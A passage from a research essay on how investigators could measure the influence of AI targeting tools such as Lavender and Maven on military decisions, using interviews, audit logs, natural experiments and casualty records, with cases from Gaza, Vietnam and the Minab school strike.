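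"Corroborated" is also a weaker claim here than it sounds, because some of the Post's anonymous sources may have been among Abraham's six, and readers cannot tell. Reporters could reduce this problem by asking each source which other outlets they have spoken to, and publishing how many had already spoken to another outlet.

Readers can compare what a speaker says in different interviews only if the speaker is named. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli army, says in AFCEA's *Targeting Tomorrow* that the quality of targets was rising and that the Gospel's 200th target was essentially as good as its first. He told the Post that AI was a game-changer for pace but, he thought, not for quality. He may have changed his mind, or he may have meant the quality of the intelligence in one interview and the quality of decisions in the other.

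The army's reply and B.'s account could both be accurate, because the reply describes what directives require and B. describes what staff did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The two sides contradict each other most clearly on whether Lavender predicts membership of an armed group. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge such claims unless the army opens its systems to them.

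### What the two numbers can support

At B.'s 20 seconds each, 60 checks take only 20 minutes. Unless B. had a great deal of other work on each target, there was time for longer checks, and B. or B.'s superiors had decided that hearing a voice was enough to approve a target. The 20-second figure therefore doesn't prove, as people often assume, that the software produced targets faster than anyone could check them.

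If Lavender was wrong 10 per cent of the time, 3,700 of the 37,000 people on its list were there by mistake. The precision of that estimate depends on the sample size. If the unit checked 100 names and found 10 errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 5 to 18 per cent, or about 1,800 to 6,500 people.

How the staff checked the names matters even more, because if they compared them with the same phone records that Lavender had used, they could have repeated its mistakes. Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official, argues in Responsible Statecraft's *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians* that the true error could be much greater, depending on whom Israel counts as a militant. She gives the example of people who move house often, which most of Gaza's population had been forced to do. Even an exact error rate for the list would not give the error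 rate for strikes, because officers might have removed some of the wrong names before an attack.

### Reconciling the testimony with the experiment

In *Black Box Warfare*, Israeli personnel approved strikes less readily when the information came from AI than from human analysts. Abraham's sources, however, describe colleagues who approved AI recommendations almost automatically. Both can be true if officers checked human analysts' recommendations even less carefully, but the Post's interviews suggest a better explanation.

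A former senior official told the Post that reports to the leadership did not show whether intelligence came from human analysts or AI, so senior commanders could not tell. Analysts could click through to the information behind a prediction, but another former official doubted that even the people who wrote the reports always knew the source. Participants in the experiment were told where the information came from, so it measured a reluctance to rely on algorithms that many real decision-makers could not have felt, because they did not know when an algorithm was involved.

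Policy could also have overridden individual reluctance. An analyst whose orders require one confirming source instead of two will approve more targets, regardless of their opinion of the software. In his AFCEA interview, Mimran describes over-reliance as a situation in which anyone who departs from the system's recommendation has to explain why. Participants in an experiment don't face that requirement.

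Good interviews could show whether officers checked AI nominations lightly because of a permissive policy or because of automation bias. If policy was the cause, they would have checked human analysts' nominations just as lightly, and checks would have become shorter when an order changed. If automation bias was the cause, they would have checked AI nominations less than human ones, and the gap would probably have grown as they got used to the tool. B. said that staff came to rely on the system "at some point". That could mean that they grew to trust it or that they were following a new instruction after the sample of names, and the quoted passage doesn't show which.

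Wartime pressure probably helped shorten the checks. An intelligence officer quoted by Ynetnews said superiors were always pressing staff for more targets. Soldiers told the newspaper Haaretz that reservists who had never served in intelligence joined the targeting staff, according to Common Dreams' *IDF Vets*. But the pressure, the looser rules and the untrained staff all arrived at about the same time, so we cannot tell from the timing alone which of them shortened the checks.

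Who chose to speak could also have widened the gap between the testimony and the experiment. The Post reported that the army's target centre had about 300 staff early in the war. The six witnesses' accounts could read the same whether a tenth of those staff (30 people) or nine-tenths had barely checked their targets. People who checked carefully may see no reason to contact a reporter, while those who did the worst things may be afraid to. Abraham said that some of the film's interviewees spoke out of indifference or pride, so not everyone who talks is remorseful.

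This selection matters much less for claims about orders, because one truthful officer's account of being told to confirm only a target's sex is enough to show that the instruction was given. Estimating how many officers followed it requires a sample that does not depend on who wanted to speak.

Being studied may have influenced both groups. Officers in an experiment about AI may try to look cautious. A witness who calls himself a cog, as some in *NAZA* do, admits taking part but shifts some of the blame to the machine or his commanders. B.'s confession is embarrassing, which makes it more believable, but it also blames Lavender for the result.

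The best-supported explanations are the hidden origin of the intelligence and the relaxed rules, because several people described specific procedures. None of the testimony shows that individual officers trusted Lavender more than they would have trusted a human analyst with the same record.

### Academic interviews

*Israel, AI, and the Military*, a 2026 ethnography by Cambridge researcher Sophia Goodfriend, draws on interviews with veterans of Israeli intelligence units. Goodfriend argues that AI systems corrode soldiers' capacity for moral reasoning, and she describes the systems as "de-skilling". Staff who coordinated air strikes saw the battlefield through keyword searches and machine-translated transcripts, which distanced them from the violence. In her summary, Goodfriend does not say how many veterans she interviewed or how she recruited them, so readers cannot tell from it how widely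 the findings apply.

Goodfriend's account of what staff saw is valuable because interviewees can describe their own work. De-skilling is harder to establish because it is a change over time. The Post reports that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, cut Arabic specialists and that 60 per cent of its employees worked in engineering and technology by October 2023, twice as many as a decade earlier. The unit could have lost skill because it hired different people, even if the software made no individual analyst worse. Interviews with analysts who did the same job before and after the tools arrived would help to separate these explanations.

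American interviews, such as Probasco's on building Maven and Hawley's on the Patriot shootdowns, have mostly served other purposes. To compare Israel with other militaries, researchers would need to interview American, Ukrainian and European staff about their own recent decisions. If officers under stricter rules on civilian harm also stopped checking after a few months, Israel's wartime policy would be a weaker explanation for why Israeli officers stopped.

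### Why people cannot report their own bias

Officers can often report what they did, such as which screen they opened, whom they called, and whether they listened to a recording. They are much less able to say whether the software biased them. To report that they followed a wrong recommendation (an error of commission), they would have to know it was wrong. If they had realised this at the time, they would probably not have followed it, and if nobody investigated the strike, they may never find out.

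Interviewees would also have to know what they would have decided without the recommendation. People readily give reasons for their choices, but those reasons can be wrong. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason. An officer could likewise be influenced by a target's place at the top of a list and sincerely say that the intelligence was the reason for choosing it.

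B.'s statement about having "zero added value" is therefore weaker evidence than B.'s description of the voice check. To judge the check's value, B. would need to know how many mistaken targets it had removed. An officer who says he never defers to the software has the same problem. Even estimates of time are doubtful, because people who have done a task hundreds of times tend to remember a typical case and forget the exceptions.

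### Reconstructing one decision

Interviewers can get better evidence by asking about a particular case instead of general habits. The critical decision method, which the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed in the 1980s in studies of fire commanders, takes a person through one incident several times. For a targeting officer, it could work like this:

1. The officer picks a recent nomination that was difficult and tells the story without interruption.
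2. The interviewer and the officer build a timeline and mark each point at which the officer could have acted differently.
3. They return to each point. What was on the screen? What did the officer open, and what was available but left unopened?
4. The interviewer changes a detail. Would the officer have approved the target if the score had been lower, or if a colleague had suggested it?

The answers in the last step are guesses about what might have happened, so they can suggest an experiment but can't replace one. The earlier steps produce details that other people can confirm or contradict. Some of *NAZA*'s interviewees also drew the screens they had used, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Troubling documentary 'NAZA' details Israel's AI-assisted airstrikes in Gaza* (2026). If several people separately draw the same screen and their sketches agree, that is much better evidence than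 one person's memory.

Interviewers should also speak to several people in the chain that handled the same case, because their accounts can conflict. Accounts conflict over the Israeli strike on the Jabalia refugee camp on 31 October 2023, which targeted Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas battalion commander, although this dispute does not concern AI. *Israeli soldiers say ordered to drop heavy bombs on inhabited Gaza buildings* (Anews, 2026) reports that a soldier who took part recalled estimates of 250 to 300 civilian casualties, while the army says that it replanned the strike several times and that the expected number "was not in the hundreds". Common Dreams, which summarises the same Haaretz report, mentions a calculation of roughly 100 killed or wounded.

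All these accounts could be honest. The army says that intelligence staff often see only the early stages of planning and mistake a preliminary estimate for the final one. An interviewer could test this by asking the soldier when he saw the figure and whether he saw a later one, then interviewing the officer who submitted the final plan. People who plan a strike may also know its expected effects much better than its actual effects. The soldier believed that about 250 people had died, whereas Le Monde's figures, as Asharq Al-Awsat reports them, are 126 dead and about 280 injured.

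A researcher who suspects rubber-stamping should look hardest for evidence against it, by asking every interviewee about the last recommendation they rejected and seeking out people known for rejecting many. If nobody can recall a rejection, the suspicion becomes much stronger, but detailed accounts of a dozen rejections would show that at least some officers were checking.

Researchers should publish the questions they could not ask and those that interviewees declined to answer. In Israel it is a crime to describe military technology without government approval, so a witness may describe how officers checked a target's voice but refuse to say what score put a person on the target list. Without a note of that refusal, readers might assume the score was unimportant, when it may have determined how many innocent people were on the list for officers to catch.

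## System logs and strike records

Software can record what officers do as they do it, so researchers don't have to rely on memory or on who is willing to talk. An audit log is a system's time-stamped record of what it showed and what each user did. B. estimated from memory that checking a Lavender target took about 20 seconds. A log of the same work would show how long every check lasted, including checks by staff who never spoke to a reporter.

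### Where records contradict memory

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. Crew members told the Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, that the aircraft was descending, and one had reported a military transponder code. Data tapes from the ship's Aegis system showed that the airliner had climbed steadily since take-off and had sent a civilian code. The inquiry concluded that stress and unconscious distortion of the data might have played a major role in the incident. Without the tapes, investigators would have had mistaken accounts from several witnesses who agreed with one another.

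The inquiry also found that Aegis had worked as designed and that identifying the type of aircraft was the crew's job. The data pointed to a civilian aircraft, which may be what Kahn and colleagues mean when they say that the system identified it correctly. But if Aegis made no identification, the crew had none to follow or reject. They misread or misreported accurate data, so the shootdown is a poor example of either automation bias or algorithm aversion, the two ways scholars have read the case.

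Later analysts have questioned whether everyone on board the Vincennes saw accurate data. The ship and a nearby frigate had given the airliner different track numbers, and the system kept the frigate's. In a 2001 article on data quality, Craig Fisher and Bruce Kingma described how the system then gave the discarded number to a distant aircraft that was descending. Anyone who typed in that number would have seen the correct altitude for the wrong plane. A log therefore has to record what each person's screen showed as well as the data the system held.

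Records of what operators said are useful too. On 21 February 2010, American helicopters attacked three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, after a Predator drone crew in Nevada had followed them for hours. US officials counted 15 or 16 dead, and village elders counted 23. All the dead were civilians. The Los Angeles Times obtained the transcript of the crew's conversations under the Freedom of Information Act and published an account in 2011. Video analysts in Florida had reported seeing children, the crew had objected, and later reports called the children "adolescents."

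No AI tool was involved, but the same thing could happen to a software warning. A log of clicks would show that somebody changed the entry from "child" to "adolescent", but only the transcript shows that the crew argued for the change because they doubted that children would be out at that hour.

### What a useful log holds

| Entry | What a researcher could learn |
|---|---|
| Recommendation and confidence score, as displayed | How closely approvals follow the score |
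| Candidates the software dropped | What operators had no chance to consider |
| Software version and data sources | Whether decisions changed after an update |
| Place in the list, and any warnings | Whether position matters, and who dismissed a warning |
| Evidence opened, and for how long | Whether anyone looked beyond the label |
| Edits to the score, location or category | Whether staff altered the case before the decision |
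| Approval, rejection or no decision, with the user's role | Whether analysts, lawyers and commanders rely on the tool differently |
| Reasons given | What the officer thought was decisive |
| Strike number and result | Which casualty records belong to the case |

Some of these entries are easy to misread. A record that a photograph was open doesn't prove that the officer looked at it. Officers who must pick a reason from a menu 50 times a shift will probably start picking the same one, so the entry may not show their actual reason.

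Researchers can easily forget to count "no decision" as an outcome. Suppose officers approve 60 of 100 nominations, reject 10 and let 30 expire. The approval rate is 86 per cent if the log contains only explicit decisions and 60 per cent if it contains every nomination. Someone who saw only the higher figure might suspect rubber-stamping, even though the officers left 40 of the 100 unapproved.

Checking logs can also change behaviour. If officers know that an inspector will check whether they opened the imagery, they will open it, and after a few months that entry will be weaker evidence that they examined it. Researchers would do better to rely on entries that nobody uses to assess officers.

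### What Maven records and what policy asks for

Public descriptions of Maven explain what users can do but not what the system stores about them. CSIS describes how users validate the labels that AI models put on objects, and a log could record each validation. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports on a June 2025 demonstration of Target Workbench, a Palantir application that the US Air Force uses. The application's AI can scan data for signs of civilians near a proposed target, and users confirm or reject each detection.

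The same software can require a "collateral concern check", which searches the area around a target for schools, hospitals and homes. The customer chooses the search radius, the number of checks and which lists to search, but the global No Strike List is always included. Palantir's engineers acknowledge that this list can be out of date. A log that recorded only "check passed" would therefore be almost useless to an investigator, who would need to know which lists the software searched, how old they were and what search radius it used.

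Palantir advertises audit logs for its commercial software, so Maven probably keeps some. But companies usually design such logs to catch leaks and misuse, which only requires recording who opened which file. To study an officer's judgement, researchers also need to know the score, the warning and the screen layout that the officer saw.

Official policy on traceability is general. The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles include "traceable", defined there as using transparent and auditable methods, data sources and design documents. NATO's 2021 AI strategy lists "explainability and traceability" among its principles. The UK Ministry of Defence's 2022 principles cover roughly the same subject under "understanding" and "responsibility", and a 2024 directive, JSP 936, sets out how project teams should apply them. The American and NATO principles mostly concern how developers build and test a system,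 so a force could satisfy their wording without recording which evidence an officer opened before approving a strike.

Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace group Project Ploughshares, calls in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* for operators, commanders and legal advisers to document their decisions in a form that supports independent review. She does not specify what they should record. If a government accepted her proposal, its value to researchers would depend on the details, because a form filled in after the strike would still rely on memory.

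### Experiments that nobody planned

Even a complete log would show only decisions made with the tool. To estimate the tool's effect, researchers also need similar decisions made without it or with a different version. They can sometimes find these in a natural experiment, where circumstances rather than researchers assign similar cases to different treatments.

Armies seldom give new software to every unit on the same day. Suppose one headquarters receives a tool in March and its nominations rise from 60 a week to 150. Another, which will not receive it until September, goes from 50 to 80 over the same months because the fighting has intensified. The tool's estimated effect is the difference between the two increases:

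*(150 − 60) − (80 − 50) = 60 nominations a week*

The estimate is right only if both headquarters would have seen equal growth without the tool. If the army gave the tool first to the headquarters that expected heavier fighting, the estimate will include the effect of that fighting. Researchers can check whether the two followed similar trends for several months before the tool was introduced. Similar trends would make the assumption more plausible but wouldn't prove it.

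The time for using this design is also limited, because it needs units that don't yet have the tool. Maven has spread so widely that old records from units that received it late may soon be the only comparison left.

Outages allow shorter comparisons between decisions made with and without the tool. If a server fails for six hours, staff must work by hand, and researchers can compare their decisions with those from the hours before, assuming the cases are similar. That assumption is reasonable if a builder cut a cable, but much less so if the enemy was jamming the network or the system crashed under a surge of work, since those hours would have been unusual anyway. The staff's handwritten decisions would also have to survive, or the log would be missing the decisions made during the outage.

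Updates are more common. The forced removal of Claude from contractors' Pentagon work is a promising case because it is unrelated to battlefield conditions. Researchers could compare decisions made shortly before and after the switch. But if officers' habits or the enemy's tactics changed in the same weeks, researchers would mistake those changes for the effect of the model.

It would be safer to run both versions on the same stored cases. Most recommendations will probably be identical, and researchers can concentrate on those that differ. The Pentagon could test the re-checking functions that Palantir added to Maven after the Minab strike in this way. A source quoted in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* said that the functions had already found some anomalies. Running them on the first day's list of more than 1,000 targets would show whether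 they flagged the school and how many sound targets they also flagged. If they flagged 900 targets, including the school, they would give staff little help. The test would show what the software would have displayed, but not whether anyone would have paid attention to it.

Showing nominations in random order is the easiest of these designs to introduce deliberately, because nobody has to work without the tool. Commanders will want urgent targets first, but many nominations have equal scores, and the software could put those in random order. If officers approve 70 per cent of the nominations at the top of a tied group and 55 per cent of those at the bottom, position is changing their decisions. The log would need to record the order each officer saw.

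### A jump at 80

Many programs turn a score into a label, and the cut-off can serve as a natural experiment. Suppose that a tool scores nominations from 0 to 100 and labels those with 80 or more "high confidence", and that officers approve 55 per cent of nominations that score 79 and 75 per cent of those that score 80. A one-point difference in score should hardly matter, so the jump of 20 percentage points looks like the effect of the label.

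Some of the 20-point jump in the approval rate between scores of 79 and 80 might be the ordinary effect of a higher score. If the rate rises by one percentage point for each point of score both below 79 and above 80, it would have risen by about one point here without any label, which leaves 19 points. Sampling error matters more, because with 200 independent nominations at each score, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the jump runs from about 11 to 29 points.

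The comparison works only if cases just below and just above 80 are otherwise alike, and staff can spoil that. An analyst who believes in a target that scores 79 may add another report or redraw its outline until the score reaches 80. The figures below are invented so that the label has no effect at all:

| | Score 79 | Score 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Before adjustment: strong cases | 50 | 50 |
| Before adjustment: weak cases | 50 | 50 |
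| After adjustment: strong cases | 10 | 90 |
| After adjustment: weak cases | 50 | 50 |
| Approved after adjustment | 33 of 60 (55%) | 105 of 140 (75%) |

Officers in this example approve 90 per cent of strong cases and 48 per cent of weak ones, whatever the label, so before any adjustment they would approve 69 per cent at both scores. The analysts create the whole 20-point jump by moving 40 strong cases over the line. The resulting counts, 60 cases on one side and 140 on the other, suggest that scores were adjusted, because an untouched list should have roughly equal numbers. A log of edits would be better still, since researchers could use it to recover each nomination's original score.

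Another rule might also begin at 80. For example, nominations at or above that score might need one confirming source instead of two, go to a more senior officer, or come with extra drone footage. The jump would then include the effects of both the label and the rule, and no amount of data from that cut-off could separate them. Researchers would need a unit that used the label without the rule, or a period when the software calculated the scores but did not display the label.

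Even a clean result applies only to nominations that score near 80. Officers might ignore the label on a nomination that scores 97 because its evidence is overwhelming. A jump in approvals also doesn't prove automation bias, since that depends on whether the extra approvals were mistakes.

### The computer scores of the Vietnam War

In *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, the economists Dell and Querubin (2017) used this kind of cut-off to study US bombing in South Vietnam. They examined a computer program that rated the security of hamlets and found that rounding in its calculations had changed where the United States bombed.

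US advisers had started grading hamlets from A (very secure) to E (very insecure) by judgement in 1967. After two studies found that the grades did not always match conditions, a consulting firm built a formula. From July 1969 advisers answered 169 questions about each hamlet, some monthly and some quarterly, and a mainframe computer turned the answers into a grade:

1. The program divided most of the questions among 19 topics. For each topic it began by treating the five grades as equally likely.
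2. It revised those probabilities with Bayes's rule, a formula for updating beliefs in the light of evidence. For this it used tables of how likely each answer would be in an A hamlet, a B hamlet and so on.
3. It gave an A five points and an E one point, and calculated the average, weighted by the probabilities.
4. It rounded this average to a whole number.
5. It combined the 19 rounded scores two or three at a time until one grade remained, which went to military planners.

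A hamlet with a 60 per cent chance of being an A on some topic, a 30 per cent chance of being a B and a 10 per cent chance of being a C had an average of 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 3 = 4.5, which the program rounded up to 5. With chances of 59, 31 and 10 per cent, the average was 4.49 and the score was 4. The program combined two topics by averaging their scores and rounding down, so this small difference could turn a final A into a B.

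The tables behind the formula were rather arbitrary. For one topic, the designers had asked officers to estimate the probabilities, received widely varying answers, dropped the most extreme and averaged the rest. This arbitrariness helped Dell and Querubin, because it meant that hamlets just above and just below a cut-off differed mostly by chance.

Hamlets just below a cut-off had air or artillery fire near an inhabited area in a larger share of months in the following quarter than hamlets just above it. The difference was 5.4 percentage points (standard error 1.4, 95 per cent confidence interval about 2.7 to 8.1), compared with an average of 28 per cent of months. Near the line between A and B, the chance of being hit in a given month doubled from about 5 to 10 per cent.

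Dell and Querubin tested the weaknesses that would undermine the invented case above:

- **Adjusted scores.** Advisers in the field did not know the probability tables, and nobody saw the unrounded scores, so it would have been hard to push a hamlet over the line. There was no bunching of hamlets on either side.
- **Unlike cases.** Hamlets on the two sides had suffered similar bombing before the grades came out. A few of the more than 40 characteristics compared did differ, about as many as chance would produce.
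- **Other rules.** The grades had no detectable immediate effect on ground operations, naval attacks or development teams. One earlier campaign had used them to choose hamlets, but it had ended before the period studied.
- **A trial without the label.** In 1969 the computer calculated the scores but planners did not receive them. Falling below a cut-off that year had no significant effect on bombing.

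The pilot year, 1969, provides especially convincing evidence. If something about low-scoring hamlets other than their scores had attracted bombing, it should have done so that year as well.

Dell and Querubin found that rounding shifted bombing almost at random, so they could measure the bombing's effects. They divided the change in an outcome at the cut-off by the change in bombing there. Going from no strikes to the average level raised the probability that a village had an active communist guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points, against a mean of 38 per cent. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from about 5 to 49 points, but the effect is the opposite of what the bombing was supposed to achieve.

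The earlier step is more relevant to a study of AI targeting because it measures how far planners relied on a computer's output. It does not show that they relied on it too much. Planners saw only the letter grade, so they had good reason to treat a B hamlet as less secure than an A hamlet, even when the underlying scores were 4.49 and 4.51. An officer who can see that two scores are 79 and 80 has less excuse for treating them differently.

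The estimate covers only places where the grade decided whether planners bombed. Planners with detailed intelligence on a valuable target would have bombed it whatever its grade. Bombing also made a hamlet less secure, which lowered its next grade and brought more bombing. A modern tool could create a similar loop if people near a strike moved house or changed phones and the software treated such behaviour as suspicious. A researcher who used only the later scores would then miss that the tool had helped produce them.

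The evidence survived by luck. The electronic data would probably have been destroyed, but lawyers in a case against IBM subpoenaed the tapes from two of its mainframes, and the tapes are now in the US National Archives. Dell and Querubin found the probability tables among uncatalogued papers at Fort McNair, an Army base in Washington, which let them recompute the decimals that the mainframe had never saved. Their article appeared 44 years after the last scores. The bombing data were in worse condition. The Air Force had changed systems during the war and left fragmentary records, which lacked the type of target for 71 per cent of the strikes Dell and Querubin studied.

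### Who was killed

Decision logs show whether officers relied on a tool, but researchers also need strike and casualty records to learn whether people died as a result. Official records are incomplete because a force investigates only some of its strikes, which is another instance of the selective labels problem.

In December 2021 The New York Times published more than 1,300 confidential Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties, mainly from the air war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. The reporter Azmat Khan had obtained them through freedom-of-information requests and lawsuits, and she visited many of the casualty sites. The New York Times reported that the military attributed 4 per cent of its cases to misidentification, but that misidentification was a major factor in 17 per cent of the incidents at the sites its reporters visited. Those sites were not a random sample,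 so the true rate could be higher or lower. But the gap suggests that the military's assessments would be a weak basis for judging whether a tool reduces misidentification.

Khan and Anand Gopal had earlier tried to avoid this selection by examining all 103 strikes they could find in three areas near Mosul. They reported in 2017 that one in five had killed civilians, while the US-led coalition acknowledged civilian deaths in about one in 157 of its strikes in Iraq. Even allowing for chance in a sample of 103, the rate was at least 12 per cent, far above the official one.

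An undercount of civilian deaths still gives the right ratio between strikes planned by hand and strikes planned with AI if investigators miss the same share of deaths from each. But a faster campaign leaves less time for follow-up. Suppose a slower campaign of 100 hand-planned strikes and a faster one of 100 AI-assisted strikes each kill 40 civilians, and investigators find 20 of the dead from the first but only 10 from the second. The official figures would make the AI-assisted strikes look half as deadly to civilians.

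Independent groups can count the dead without access to military files, but they can rarely tell which strikes involved AI. Marijan describes an exception. Airwars and The Independent identified Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed by a US strike in Iraq in 2024, as the first publicly known victim of an air strike in which officials had acknowledged AI-assisted targeting. The acknowledgement links his death to an AI tool, but doesn't show what the tool recommended or whether anyone would have chosen the target without it.

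### The school in Minab

The Minab strike shows what outsiders can and cannot learn. Published death tolls have ranged from 157, the figure of a UN-backed fact-finding mission, to about 180, and some reports count only the roughly 120 children killed. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* describes a more useful record, a list with the name and age of each person killed. Other researchers can correct individual entries in such a list, which they cannot do with a total.

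The Pentagon's inquiry has taken much longer. It began in March, after a preliminary assessment found that the United States was at fault. A US official told Michigan Public (2026) that investigators would interview everyone involved, from the planners to those who carried out the strike. Officials also told The New York Times (2026) that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame. In May the head of Central Command said the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In October Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported a plan to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections, and the Pentagon had still not published them in late November.

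No official inquiry has therefore publicly established what part AI played. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* summarises the UN-backed mission's 18-page report, which found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The article mentions no finding about AI in the report.

Hindustan Times, Zee News and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* all rely on a September Bloomberg report. That report's details match those in the Los Angeles Times so closely that it is safest to treat all five as one source. In that account, some staff counted on Maven to flag old intelligence.

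By contrast, three sources told CNN that the platform used to develop targets did warn users to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that the military ignored the warnings for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Staff relied on the software too much if they took the absence of a warning in Maven as reassurance, but too little if they saw correct warnings and dismissed them. Both accounts could be true, for instance if the warnings went to different people or appeared in a program other than Maven. A log of who saw which warning, and what they did next, would settle the matter.

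Claude's role is equally unclear. The Decoder reported that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Both reports may describe the same activity, since a "point of interest" can become a target a few steps later. Only the stored output, with the time and software version, could show whether Claude had handled the school's entry.

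The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, as EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reported. That is very likely, but it leaves the more important questions open:

- Did Maven propose the site, or did staff enter it and Maven merely rank it?
- Which lists did any check for nearby civilians search, and was the school on them?
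- What evidence did each person open before approving the target, and for how long?
- Did anyone remove other sites from the list because their intelligence was old?

Investigators could use the last of these to study many targets instead of a single disaster. They could take every target from the first day whose intelligence was more than, say, five years old, and count how many the staff had checked against recent imagery. They could then compare the result with target lists that Central Command had prepared by hand before it had Maven. If staff had checked 80 per cent of the old entries before Maven and only 20 per cent in 2026, the failure to check extended well beyond one school. To find out whether the cause was Maven or the rush to prepare 1,000 targets, investigators would also need lists that staff had prepared with Maven at an ordinary pace.

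## What secrecy prevents researchers from doing

Only people with access to Central Command's target lists could make this comparison, and they would need permission to publish the result. Obstacles like these support a pessimistic argument about research on AI targeting tools:

1. How a tool affects decisions depends on details of the real system, such as how often it is wrong and what it puts on the screen.
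2. Armed forces keep those details secret.
3. A finding that nobody can publish or reproduce is not evidence for outsiders.
4. Outsiders therefore cannot know how the tools affect targeting decisions.

### How much of the argument survives

Details of the real system matter for estimating how often officers make mistakes, since the Israeli personnel in the replica experiment treated AI recommendations differently once they saw more information. But some conclusions hold for any system. A force can lower its error rate per strike and still carry out more wrong strikes by making more strikes overall. Holbrook's drone simulations also showed that people can have the final say and still be easily swayed.

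Secrecy about AI targeting tools is only partial. Palantir demonstrates its software in public, and soldiers told Probasco's team that they switched off algorithms when accuracy fell. Secrecy mostly covers figures and individual cases: current error rates, score cut-offs, target nominations and the logs of who approved them.

The claim about evidence confuses being unable to publish a finding with being unable to reproduce it. Outsiders don't have a finding that nobody can publish, but a published finding can be good evidence even if nobody can reproduce it. For example, nobody can rerun the last minutes of Iran Air Flight 655, and the public had to rely on the US Navy's reading of its own tapes. That reading was believable partly because it contradicted what the Navy's own crew had reported.

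An official statement is weaker evidence the more likely officials would be to make it if it were false. Suppose that a force would announce good results 90 per cent of the time if its tool worked and 60 per cent of the time if it didn't. An announcement then multiplies the odds that the tool works by 1.5 (0.9 ÷ 0.6), which raises an undecided reader's estimate of the chance that it works from 50 to 60 per cent. Suppose also that the force would report bad results 30 per cent of the time if the tool failed and 2 per cent of the time if it worked. Such a report multiplies the odds that the tool failed by 15 (0.3 ÷ 0.02), which raises the same reader's estimate of the chance of failure from 50 to 94 per cent.

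Outsiders cannot currently say how often officers who use Maven or Lavender approve a wrong recommendation, or whether they would make fewer mistakes without the software. The dispute is about these questions, and governments could make them much easier to answer by changing what they release.

### Five obstacles

Secrecy creates or worsens five obstacles, which affect some methods much more than others:

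| Obstacle | Experiments | Exercises | Observation | Interviews | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No access to the system | Need a replica | Cannot test the real tool | People visible, screens hidden | Rely on descriptions | No data |
| No access to users | Use students or veterans | Cannot take place | Cannot take place | Veterans and leakers only | Clicks without reasons |
| No ground truth | Researchers set it | Organisers set it | Errors uncountable | Errors uncountable | Reliance measurable, errors not |
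| No permission to publish | Rarely a problem for independent teams | Results stay inside | Results stay inside | Speakers risk prosecution | Results stay inside |
| No replication | Others can repeat the task | Only the force can repeat it | Others cannot visit | Others cannot find the speakers | Others cannot check the analysis |

Secrecy restricts experiments least and research using logs most, which is unfortunate because the logs record real decisions. Removing one obstacle may also achieve little while another remains. For example, Probasco's team watched soldiers use Maven but considered details of its use unsuitable for publication. Ground truth differs from the rest because a government cannot always grant access to it. If nobody investigated a strike, even a researcher cleared to see classified material may have no way to learn who died.

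### What the US government may classify

President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets out the main American rules on classification. Officials may classify information only if the government owns, produces or controls it, it belongs to one of eight categories, and they can identify or describe the damage that disclosure could do. The categories include military operations and the "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems". Almost everything about a targeting tool fits one of them, so in practice classification depends on whether disclosure could do damage.

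The condition about government control means that officials cannot classify independent work, such as Airwars' list of the dead in Minab or a replica that a university builds from public material. But they can classify a collection of individually harmless government records if together the records reveal something new and damaging. A table that matched server outages with approval totals might qualify, although neither column would alone. The order also presumes that unauthorised disclosure of a foreign government's information causes damage, which could complicate releasing data from exercises with allied operators.

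Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to spare anyone embarrassment. If they have significant doubt about the need for secrecy, they must leave the information unclassified. They must also set a date for the secrecy to end, normally within ten years and at most 25, with exceptions for matters such as the identity of human sources. An evaluation of Maven from 2026 could therefore stay secret until 2036 or 2051. If officials chose the ten-year period for the number of strikes that Maven's algorithms aided in Iraq and Syria in December 2017, its secrecy would be due to end in December 2027.

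These limits work less well in practice. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (2026) reports that officials made 58,501 original decisions to classify information in 2017, and 49 million derivative ones. An original decision involves a fresh judgement about damage, while in a derivative one someone copies a marking from an earlier document or follows a guide. There were more than 800 derivative decisions for each original one. The government has published no overall count since, because the agencies' data were so poor. The Pentagon's deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, also complained that outdated procedures led to "incorrect classifications" when he ordered a trial of AI tools for classifying documents in October 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*.

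### Getting records and publishing results

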